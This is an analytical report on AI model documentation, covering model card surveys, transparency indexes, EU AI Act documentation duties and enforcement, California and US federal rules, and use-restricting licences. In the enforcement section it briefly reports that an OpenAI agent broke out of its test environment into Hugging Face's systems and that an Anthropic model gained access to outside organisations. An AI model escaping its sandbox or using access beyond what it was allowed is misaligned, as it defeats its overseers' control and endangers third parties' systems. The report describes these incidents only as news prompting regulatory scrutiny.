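Early surveys of Hugging Face found large gaps in model documentation. One study of 159,000 models, summarised in *When Models Meet Users* (2026), found that 14% disclosed their training datasets, 18% gave information on bias and 32% specified a licence. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards in 2024. According to *MetaGAI* (2026), they mainly found that quality varied widely and that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Both studies are now mainly a baseline, because developers created about 100,000 model repositories on Hugging Face in 2022 and more than 1.1 million in 2025.

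Chae and colleagues took the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on 11 January 2026 and checked what came with each.

| What the model came with | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card in any form | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-related fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Nearly every popular model has a card, and 75.2% of the cards appear to deal with safety. The second figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a keyword search. The researchers based their keywords on a catalogue of generative AI risks from NIST, the US standards institute, and counted a risk as present if a card contained at least one of its keywords. The two most common categories were information security (288 models) and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers (256 models). But the keywords for the second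 category include every word that starts with "capabilit", and "capabilities" is also a keyword for information security. A card that mentioned a model's "reasoning capabilities" would therefore have counted in both categories, even if it didn't discuss hacking or weapons. The count for harmful bias, 183 models, is probably more reliable because its keywords are narrower.

Chae and colleagues recognise that a safety section can contain the keywords but little substance. They complain that many sections give only general warnings, such as that a model may generate harmful content, and omit what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. They propose a separate safety card in which developers would record how the model responded to direct harmful requests, to the same requests as role-play, and to gradual escalation over several turns. Developers would also record the size of the test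 and who or what judged the answers.

The share of models with an acceptable use policy depends on whether Qwen, the model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, is counted. Alibaba has a usage policy, but neither its model cards nor its licences mention it, so Chae and colleagues did not count it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the 500, and counting them would have raised the share from 21.2% to about 40%. Excluding them seems right for a study of documentation, because a developer who reads only the card would not learn of the policy. Of the 106 models with a policy, 89 have it inside a custom licence, and the other 17 are Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy. Permissive licences cover 307 of the 500 models, including 223 under Apache 2.0 and 63 under MIT, and Chae and colleagues argue that such licences leave little legal room for a list of forbidden uses.

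They also tested whether more popular models have fuller documentation. Downloads accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the number of governance-related keywords in a model's card (R² below 0.01). The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while Qwen's contained few. Among these models, users therefore don't seem to reward good documentation with downloads. All 500 are very popular, though, so the result can't show whether documentation helps an obscure model become popular.

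In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) narrowed 2.9 million models on Hugging Face to the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They used a program that tried to convert each model's page into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what went into the model. The program found a licence for 73% of the models, training datasets for 39%, technical limitations for 17% and an assessment of safety risks for 10%. Almost every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions (0.2%) contained more than placeholder text.

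Some of these figures probably reflect the program's limits more than the cards' contents. The program found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 of the most downloaded and most liked models and found explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of the cards. The card for the image generator Stable Diffusion, one of the 12, has sections on intended use, misuse, out-of-scope use, limitations and bias. The figures from Erfan and colleagues are best read as a measure of what software can extract today, which is a lower bound on what developers wrote. An automated compliance check would have only that extracted information to work with.

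The gap between the 75% of cards with safety content and the 10% with a safety assessment probably has two causes. The top 500 models come disproportionately from large companies, and a single keyword is much easier to find than an assessment. Developers who document one thing also tend to document others. They described technical limitations for 49% of models with a linked research paper and a named dataset, compared with 7% of models with neither.

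Mamirov and colleagues rated each topic in their 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements, usually in detail. About 65% covered safety evaluation and 60% bias, often superficially. About 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. Developers seem to write most about what another engineer needs to run the model, which is useful but has little to do with the principles.

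### Scoring the large developers

For their main results, Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models on a 100-point weighted list. Safety evaluation counts for 25 points and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, for 20. Model details and training data get 15 each, and intended use gets 10. The remaining 15 points cover inputs and outputs, implementation and energy use, and risk mitigation. For each item, a program searches the web for public documents, and three language models vote on whether the information is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

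Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI scored about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The 50 models lost the most points on deceptive behaviour (148 of a possible 200), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these topics is worth 4 points per model.

However, xAI tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest score, 14 out of 100, in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). IBM had the highest, with 95. Researchers from Stanford and other universities have used the index since 2023 to score companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators.

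The scores probably differ mostly because their lists cover different subjects. Nearly half of the Atlas score depends on safety and critical risks, and xAI's documents for Grok 4.1 concentrate on subjects like refusals and dangerous uses. Of the Index's 100 indicators, 34 cover what went into the model, including data, labour and computing power, and many others cover its use and effects after release. The Index also assessed an older model, Grok 3. A buyer worried about jailbreaks could use the Atlas score and an author worried about copyright could use the Index, but neither score measures transparency in general.

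A third list produced scores in between. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, assessed 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the EU AI Act. The average score was 26.9 out of 42, or 64%. The highest, 38, went to Apertus 70B, whose Swiss developers designed it with the Act in mind. Its score suggests that other developers could provide much of what they leave out.

The Index is the only one of these measures with a history, but its method has changed with each edition.

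| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Indicators | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, research by the Index team on 6 | Revised 100 | 40.7 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the new procedure, which let companies earn points by putting previously unpublished facts into their reports. On average, they did so for 16.6 indicators. The public still benefited, because it could read the reports. In 2025 the researchers made several indicators stricter and added new ones, for example on how companies acquire data. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four ranked in the bottom half. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been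 about 49. The drop from 58 to 40.7 therefore overstates how much established companies changed.

Still, some of the decline is real. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French company Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. Stricter indicators cannot easily explain drops that large, because Amazon lost only 2 points under the same rules. Companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

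The lowest scores were for training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects on society. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't rule out that a model was trained on the answers. The open-weight developers DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, so publishing the weights did not guarantee openness about anything else.

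No 2026 edition of the Index appears to have come out by early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a broader annual survey, still uses the 2025 results. It also finds that developers of leading models rarely report scores on responsible AI benchmarks.

The closest substitute is *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), which applies 24 of the 2025 indicators to 41 open models or groups of models released up to August 2026. All 24 indicators concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Every model is scored on the same list, so changes in the indicators can't explain changes in the scores. Islam and Zaman compared each release with the previous one in the same family. Across these 24 comparisons, the score fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven.

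The research model OLMo 3 scored 17, the same as OLMo 2, although it had gained three disclosures and lost three others. Meta named the sources of Llama 1's training data and the share of each, but published no equivalent breakdown for later Llama models. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over successive releases. Models released with training code and data scored 16 on average, while models released with little more than weights averaged 5. The difference is partly due to the scoring method, since some of the indicators are met by releasing the code and data.

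### Late, missing and outdated cards

A card is most useful on the day of release, when developers are deciding whether to build on the model. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 in 2025 but published its model card and technical report only after a significant delay, and that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments to release such documents. Google explained at the time that it regarded the first version as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but never released a technical report.

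Google's and OpenAI's explanations both rely on categories the companies define themselves. An "experimental" model can still have many users, and its errors affect them in the same way as any other model's would. OpenAI's reason is better, because a model that adds little to the abilities of an earlier one may add few new dangers. But readers would need test results to judge whether that was true.

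Other cards go out of date. Mamirov and colleagues observed that developers rarely revise a model's documentation after a major update. Readers may then rely on an older document without knowing whether it still applies. Islam and Zaman accepted earlier documentation as evidence only where the developer stated that the details were unchanged. Adding that statement would have prevented some of the losses they counted and taken the developer almost no effort.

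Lack of time seems to be a bigger obstacle than secrecy for ordinary developers. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face. Only 22% said they documented more than 80% of their models completely. Nearly two-thirds said time pressure often or always prevented complete documentation, about four in ten blamed the technical complexity of recording everything, and 13% gave competitive concerns as a frequent reason.

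These answers come from the 7% of invited publishers who responded, most of whom release no more than five models a year. The answers don't explain why a company worth billions leaves out its training data. Secrecy and fear of lawsuits are more plausible reasons for that. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) also cites interviews with developers who chose to document only some ethical issues.

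Ajibode and colleagues also found that publishers and users expect the same information in different places. 65% of publishers put test results in the README file, while the largest group of users, 38%, expected them in the model card. On Hugging Face these are normally the same file, so part of the disagreement may be only about names. Other differences were more substantial, such as whether training settings belong in prose or in a configuration file that lets others repeat the training.

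Users who can't find what they need search GitHub and research papers, run their own tests or choose another model. Many also distrust what they do find. Asked for their three main worries about reusing a model, 42% of users named performance that does not match the developer's claims, and 32% named incomplete or unclear documentation. A mandatory template, one of the changes users most wanted, would help with missing information but not with false claims.

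## Documentation duties in law

Hugging Face lets developers decide how much of a model card to fill in, but some laws now make documentation compulsory. The most detailed is the EU AI Act, which sets separate duties for models and systems. Article 53 has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Article 11 will apply to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, from December 2027 at the earliest. California and the US federal government require less documentation, but California makes developers publish most of what it requires.

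### Who receives what under Article 53

The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, contains four duties for providers. They must write technical documentation about the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must also inform downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own AI systems. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and they must publish a summary of the training content.

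The Act's annexes set the minimum contents of the first two documents. This table compares *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which covers the file for the AI Office, with *Annex XII* (European Commission), which covers the information for downstream providers.

| Information | AI Office, on request | Downstream providers | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, licence | Yes | Yes | No |
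| Software versions, maximum size of inputs and outputs | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Training data | In detail, including quantity, selection and checks for bias | Type, origin and curation | Summary |
| Main design choices and what the model optimises for | Yes | Not listed | No |
| Computing power, training time, energy use | Yes | Not listed | No |
| Evaluation results | Yes, with more detail for the most capable models | Not listed | No |

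Article 53 does not require a public model card. A provider could publish only the training summary and still meet all four duties. The low scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index therefore concern information that EU law mostly lets companies withhold from the public. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company with a poor score has a complete file ready for the AI Office.

Downstream providers get more information than the public but may still lack what they need most, because Annex XII does not mention test results or known failures. Article 53 partly makes up for this by requiring that the information give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, though the text does not define "good". The article also protects the provider's trade secrets. Suppose the developer of Hopkins and colleagues' health app asks how often the base model invents a dosage.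 The developer can argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without that figure, and the provider can answer that the annex does not list it.

The training data entry has a similar limit. The app's developer might learn that the base model's data included licensed medical journals and public web pages. It would probably not learn whether the data also included records from its own two hospitals, an overlap that could make the app overconfident.

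Some items in the AI Office's file also lack an agreed method of measurement. Providers must report the model's "known or estimated" energy consumption and may base an estimate on the computing power they used. The Commission can adopt rules on how to measure both energy consumption and computing power. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission was still consulting in 2026 on questions such as whether to count the energy a model uses in operation as well as in training. Until it decides, two providers could truthfully report different energy figures for training identical models.

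### The Model Documentation Form

Until a European standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 53. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act, states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", so the Commission can still find that a signatory's documentation falls short.

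Companies that sign the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) commit to draw up documentation, keep it up to date and give the relevant parts to downstream providers and the AI Office. The Code's Model Documentation Form combines the two annexes and has sections on the model's properties, distribution, licence, uses, training process, data, computing power and energy consumption. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) introduced the form, with each item marked for downstream providers, the AI Office or national authorities.

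The form is more precise than the annexes in places. It has fields for the computation used in training, as a number of operations, and for the energy, in megawatt-hours. Signatories also agree to keep old versions for ten years and normally to answer a downstream provider's request within 14 days, time limits that Article 53 does not set.

A common form would remove much of the inconsistency that Mamirov and colleagues found in the headings of public documentation. But the Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing what they enter, so the AI Office will be able to compare models far more easily than researchers or buyers. A provider can also complete the form truthfully for a model that performs badly, as it can with Puhlfürß and colleagues' requirements.

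### The open-source exemption

Article 53(2) releases some open models from part of this work.

| Duty | Exempt open model | Any other general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | No | Yes |
| Information for downstream providers | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities | Yes | Yes |

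To qualify, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The AI Office can also add a model to this category. Some of the most capable open-weight models therefore need the full documentation, whatever their licence.

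There is a reasonable case for the exemption, because anyone can download and test an open model, so a downstream developer depends less on the provider's disclosures. To qualify, the provider must also publish information on the model's architecture and use, which Article 53 does not require for closed models. But a developer cannot tell from the weights how the provider chose its data or which tests the model failed, and a small company may not be able to afford its own evaluation. The exemption removes the duty to supply those details, even where the provider has them.

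A model's licence largely determines whether its provider benefits from the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Apache 2.0 and MIT clearly qualify, and they cover 286 of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, as well as those that require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licences do.

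A licence that is free for everyone but forbids harmful uses is harder to classify. Article 53(2) requires the licence to allow "usage" and contains no exception for well-meant restrictions. On a strict reading, a licence that forbids any use, such as surveillance, fails this test. On a lenient reading, a narrow ban on building weapons is acceptable because the exemption exists to reward openness and such a ban hardly makes a model less open. A short clause against clearly dangerous or illegal uses probably has a better chance of qualifying than a long list that includes, for example, giving medical advice, but a provider that relies on the lenient reading still risks not qualifying for the exemption.

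The strict reading is awkward because a developer that tries to prevent misuse through its licence takes on two extra documentation duties, while one that permits everything avoids them. A developer could keep the exemption by moving the restrictions from the licence to a separate, non-binding policy, but it could then no longer legally enforce them.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Developers often fine-tune general-purpose models, but the Act itself does not specify how much modification makes someone a new provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the 2025 guidelines as help with this question. The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission intends to apply the law.

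The guidelines use a ratio:

computation used for the modification ÷ computation used to train the original model > 1/3

If the original training took 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model once its own training takes more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Ordinary fine-tuning takes a tiny fraction of that. A company that exceeds this threshold has to document only its modification, including any new training data, and can rely on the original provider's documents for the rest.

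Computation is easy to count but a poor measure of how much a model has changed. One developer can remove a model's safety training with little computing power, and the result may be far more dangerous than a model that another developer has trained, using much more, to write better Portuguese. Under the guidelines, only the second developer might have to document the change.

Modifiers may also be unable to work out the ratio. Computing power is included in the documentation for the AI Office but not in the documentation for downstream providers, and it is one of the subjects companies disclose least about. Where a modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the threshold at one third of 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. That is one-thirtieth of the true threshold in the example above, so a company could take on a provider's duties because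 its supplier did not disclose the computing power it used.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would become the provider of that tool. The Digital Omnibus specifies that the original provider must then give the new one sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. The authorities will be able to fine providers that refuse.

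The original provider can avoid all of this by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough, so many providers will presumably include it.

Suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems must also agree in writing what information and help they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how the provider of a model with a million anonymous downloads would sign such agreements.

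### Technical files for high-risk systems

Article 11 requires much more than Article 53. It covers systems whose failure could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery as examples. Before selling such a system, the provider must write a technical file showing that it meets the Act's requirements, including those on data, human oversight and robustness.

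Annex IV requires the provider to describe the system and how it was developed, explain why its performance measures are appropriate, and set out its risk management, later changes to the system and the plan for monitoring it in use. The provider must also assess the human oversight the system needs, a topic that none of the ten model cards in Puhlfürß and colleagues' study covered. The file must include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. A signed report is much better evidence than a statement in a model card that testing was extensive, because an investigator knows whom to ask if the report turns out to be false.

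The file goes to the authorities and to the bodies that certify some systems before sale, not to the public. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the certifying bodies have to accept. The Commission still has to write this form.

In 2025, Lucaj and colleagues published TechOps, a set of open-source templates meant to make Annex IV easier to follow. It has separate templates for datasets, models and applications, so that each team can document its own part and update it as the system changes. The researchers revised the templates after feedback from users and filled them in for three real cases: a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds the outlines of people in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. These examples show that developers can complete the templates, but not that a regulator would accept the result.

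The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The effects of the delay will last beyond these dates, because the rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without an Annex IV file. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. The rule spares companies the sometimes difficult task of documenting old products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and avoid major improvements.

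### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of general-purpose models had duties under Article 53 for a year before the Commission could penalise them for breaches. During that year, the AI Office instead held technical discussions with providers of the most advanced models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

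The European Commission can inspect models to check whether a provider's documentation is accurate. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, access may extend to source code, weights and everything the provider's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the inspectors are testing. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. A provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine.

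The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler reports that the Office expected providers to have checked whether their models fall under the Act, drafted the documentation, and either signed the Code or complied in another way. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative.

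The EU sent requests to more than 30 companies, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a post on a small Spanish technology site, describes two sets of questions, one about the security of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The second set went particularly to companies that had stayed away from the earlier discussions or had not published a training summary. If that is right, the AI Office started with a gap it could see without any special powers, which is a sensible use of a small staff. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models* that refusing a request can lead to a separate fine.

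Security incidents soon drew attention away from documentation. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

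Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, states that the AI Office questioned both companies about security, external evaluation and monitoring of use after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. A Commission spokesman had warned in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", as KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports. A recall of an open-weight model could remove it from hosting sites but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

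No fine or formal finding of infringement appears to have followed by early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office was still briefing the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work on 16 November. Four months is short for a case of this kind, so the absence of fines does not mean the documentation was adequate. The answers to the requests are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge either the companies or the regulator.

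The AI Office also needs information from people who use the models. It has opened separate complaint routes for systems it supervises directly, for downstream providers and for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) has a downloadable form for companies to report a model provider that withholds information it owes them. Companies must explain why they count as a downstream provider and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the case.

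The health app's developer could use this route if its supplier refused to explain the base model's limitations. But the developer would have to give its name, and it might hesitate to accuse a supplier that can raise prices or cut off access. Only the whistleblower tool is anonymous, and it is for individuals with a professional connection to a provider or to a company that uses the provider's system. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* adds that the Commission keeps case files for ten years after closing them.

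### References to the Act on Hugging Face

Most of the Act's documentation is private, but developers may also refer to the law in public. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) looked for such references on Hugging Face about a month after fines became possible. The researchers collected about 4.2 million cards for models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that run on the site), more than a million discussion threads, and about 72 million commit messages, the short notes that developers attach to each change.

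They searched this material for the Act's name, its abbreviation "AIA" and its official number. Two of the researchers then independently read all 3,332 matches and sorted them into categories. The two agreed on 96% and settled the rest by discussion. More than half of the matches were irrelevant or not in English. Many of the false matches came from "aia", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

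| What the text does | Cards | Discussions | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that something complies, or who is responsible | 1,129 | 16 | 63 |
| Explains the Act or uses it as data | 137 | 7 | 34 |
| Offers a tool for compliance | 116 | 3 | 35 |
| Argues that the Act does not apply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Alleges a violation | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,394 | 41 | 132 |

Only 1,394 cards mention the Act, or about one in 3,000. For models alone, the figure is about one in 2,000. About 81% of these cards contain a statement about compliance or responsibility, often only a sentence or two long. Some owners declare that their model complies, and others tell users in the EU that they are responsible for following the law. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that the statements focus on who is responsible rather than on how to comply. Readers usually can't check these statements because they don't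 cite the tests, dataset descriptions or policies that would support them.

As the researchers stress, a model card that doesn't mention the Act does not prove non-compliance. A provider can meet Article 53 without naming the Act on a card, for instance by sending its documentation to the AI Office and publishing the training summary on its own website. Most models on Hugging Face are probably not general-purpose models, and many of those that are will qualify for the open-source exemption. The search also missed cards in other languages and in private repositories. Even perfect compliance might therefore have produced few mentions, so the count of 1,394 can't serve as a compliance rate.

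The content of the mentions is better evidence than their number. One owner argued that a model was not general-purpose because its training had taken fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations. The owner attributed that threshold to the Act, but it comes from the Commission's guidelines, where it is only indicative. Another wrote that its model was "uncertified" because no authority existed to certify it. These are only two of nine such cards, but they show owners working out the law by themselves and sometimes getting it wrong.

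The discussions offer little sign that users catch false statements. One person started ten of the 15 threads that alleged a violation. Other users reported that person for spam in three of these, and owners hid two. Four of the remaining five threads concerned licences and copyright. In one thread, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had retired these models partly to prepare for the Act. Withdrawing an old model can take less work than documenting it, but researchers who rely on the model then lose the official copy.

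Mojica-Hanke and colleagues contrast the rarity of references to the Act with compliance reporting under the EU's data protection law, which they consider common. They did not count references to that law, so the size of the difference is unknown. Studies of what cards contain, whether or not the cards mention the Act, provide firmer evidence. One study they cite examined 11,682 popular dataset cards and found that 3.5% described the source data and 6.8% had a section on bias and limitations.

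The researchers recommend that Hugging Face check automatically whether a repository needs compliance information and prompt the owner to add it. These prompts would reach hobbyists who have never heard of the Act. They could also lead to more one-sentence declarations, unless owners are asked in the template to link each statement to its supporting document.

### California and US federal purchasing

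The American rules discussed here are narrower, but each names a document that developers already know how to write.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Transparency report at release, plus a safety framework from large companies | The public |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | Summary of training datasets | The public |
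| Federal memo M-26-04 | Companies selling language models to federal agencies | Model, system or data card, acceptable use policy, user guidance and a way to give feedback | The purchasing agency |

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. By the time they release such a model, they must publish its intended uses, the restrictions on its use, the languages it supports, the types of output it produces and a way to contact them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law expressly lets developers include all this in a model card or system card.

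SB 53 gives the model card a legal role that it does not have under Article 53. It also addresses two weaknesses of voluntary cards. A card published weeks after the model is late under the law, and a company cannot avoid the duty by deciding that its model is not a "frontier" model, because the law sets a computation threshold. As methods improve, however, developers can make capable models that fall below that threshold.

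Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but must describe and justify the removals. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers, so a smaller company with a frontier model does not face that penalty if it fails to publish its required report. The $1 million limit is much lower than the EU's maximum, although a lawsuit may harm a company's reputation more than its finances.

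AB 2013 has applied since the same date and covers many more developers. It has no computing threshold and no exemption for open models, and it also applies to anyone who substantially modifies a system. Developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets behind each generative AI system released since 2022. The law lists 12 subjects for the summary, including the sources or owners of the data, the number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and when the developer collected them. Systems for security, aviation and national defence are exempt.

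The phrase "high-level summary" largely lets developers decide how much detail to disclose. A statement that the data came from "publicly available sources and licensed content" touches on several of the required subjects, but a photographer could not tell from it whether her pictures were included. The statute also sets no penalty, so enforcement would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

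xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. It argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and would violate its freedom of speech by compelling it to publish. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case went on, partly because xAI had described the secrets at stake only in general terms. The decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional, but it suggests that a company needs to identify a specific secret before a court will excuse it from publishing a summary.

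The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04 in December 2025 to carry out an executive order against ideological bias in AI. The order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and the memo applies them through contracts. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. They now have to ask sellers for an acceptable use policy and for a model, system or data card that covers the training process, known risks and test scores. They can ask for more, such as details of changes another company made to the model before reselling it.

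A buyer can be an effective enforcer because a seller that wants the contract has an immediate reason to answer. If a seller breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the system. But the agency is the only party with a right to the documents, and its staff may lack the expertise to question them. A model card also doesn't provide a test of neutrality, so an agency that receives a page of benchmark scores still has to decide what a neutral answer about abortion or immigration would look like. Two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

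## Licence terms that restrict how a model is used

A licence may give a developer the power to stop uses that a model card can only warn against. The developer permits others to use the model on certain terms, and anyone who breaks them risks losing permission or being sued. Behavioural-use licences use such terms to promote safety.

### From principle to clause

In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) argued for licences that restrict how a model is used. They said that ethical guidelines have no means of enforcement and legislation lags behind technology, whereas a developer can attach a licence on the day of release. Several of them belonged to the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) initiative, which promotes such licences.

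A behavioural-use licence can have five main parts. The grant gives users permission to copy, modify and share the model. The conditions set out what users must do in return, such as keeping copyright notices. A list sets out the forbidden uses. A pass-on clause requires anyone who shares the model to impose the same list on the next user, and a termination clause ends the permission if someone breaks the terms.

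Contractor and colleagues showed how a principle could become a licence clause. The Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical guidelines, holds that people should know if an AI system made a decision affecting them. The matching clause requires the licensee (whoever receives the licence) to tell end users when the model affected such a decision. Its wording is close to the principle's, but it specifies who must act and gives the licensor a ground to sue. It doesn't provide a way to find out whether the licensee told anyone.

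Contractor and colleagues also wrote clauses based on IBM's FactSheets. One FactSheet describes a weather model that IBM trained on data from the northeastern United States and that performs very poorly elsewhere, so the clause forbids forecasts for any other region. A court could easily apply that ban, but it would have more trouble with their clause against spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", which they based on another Montreal principle. The licence for JSON, a data format, is an extreme example of vague wording. It requires that people use the software "for Good, not Evil", and Contractor and colleagues point out that most users can persuade themselves that they comply.

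Precise bans in a licence, like out-of-scope uses in a model card, work best for models with a single task, so licences for general-purpose models tend to ban broad harms.

### OpenRAIL-M clause by clause

OpenRAIL-M (the M stands for "model") is the best-known licence that restricts how a model is used. BigScience (2022), an open research collaboration, adapted it from the licence for its language model BLOOM so that any developer could use it.

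| Clause | Effect |
|---|---|
| 1. Definitions | A model that someone trains to imitate this one, for example on its output, is a derivative. Offering the model through an API is distribution. |
| 2. Copyright | Everyone receives free, perpetual and irrevocable permission to copy, modify and share the model. |
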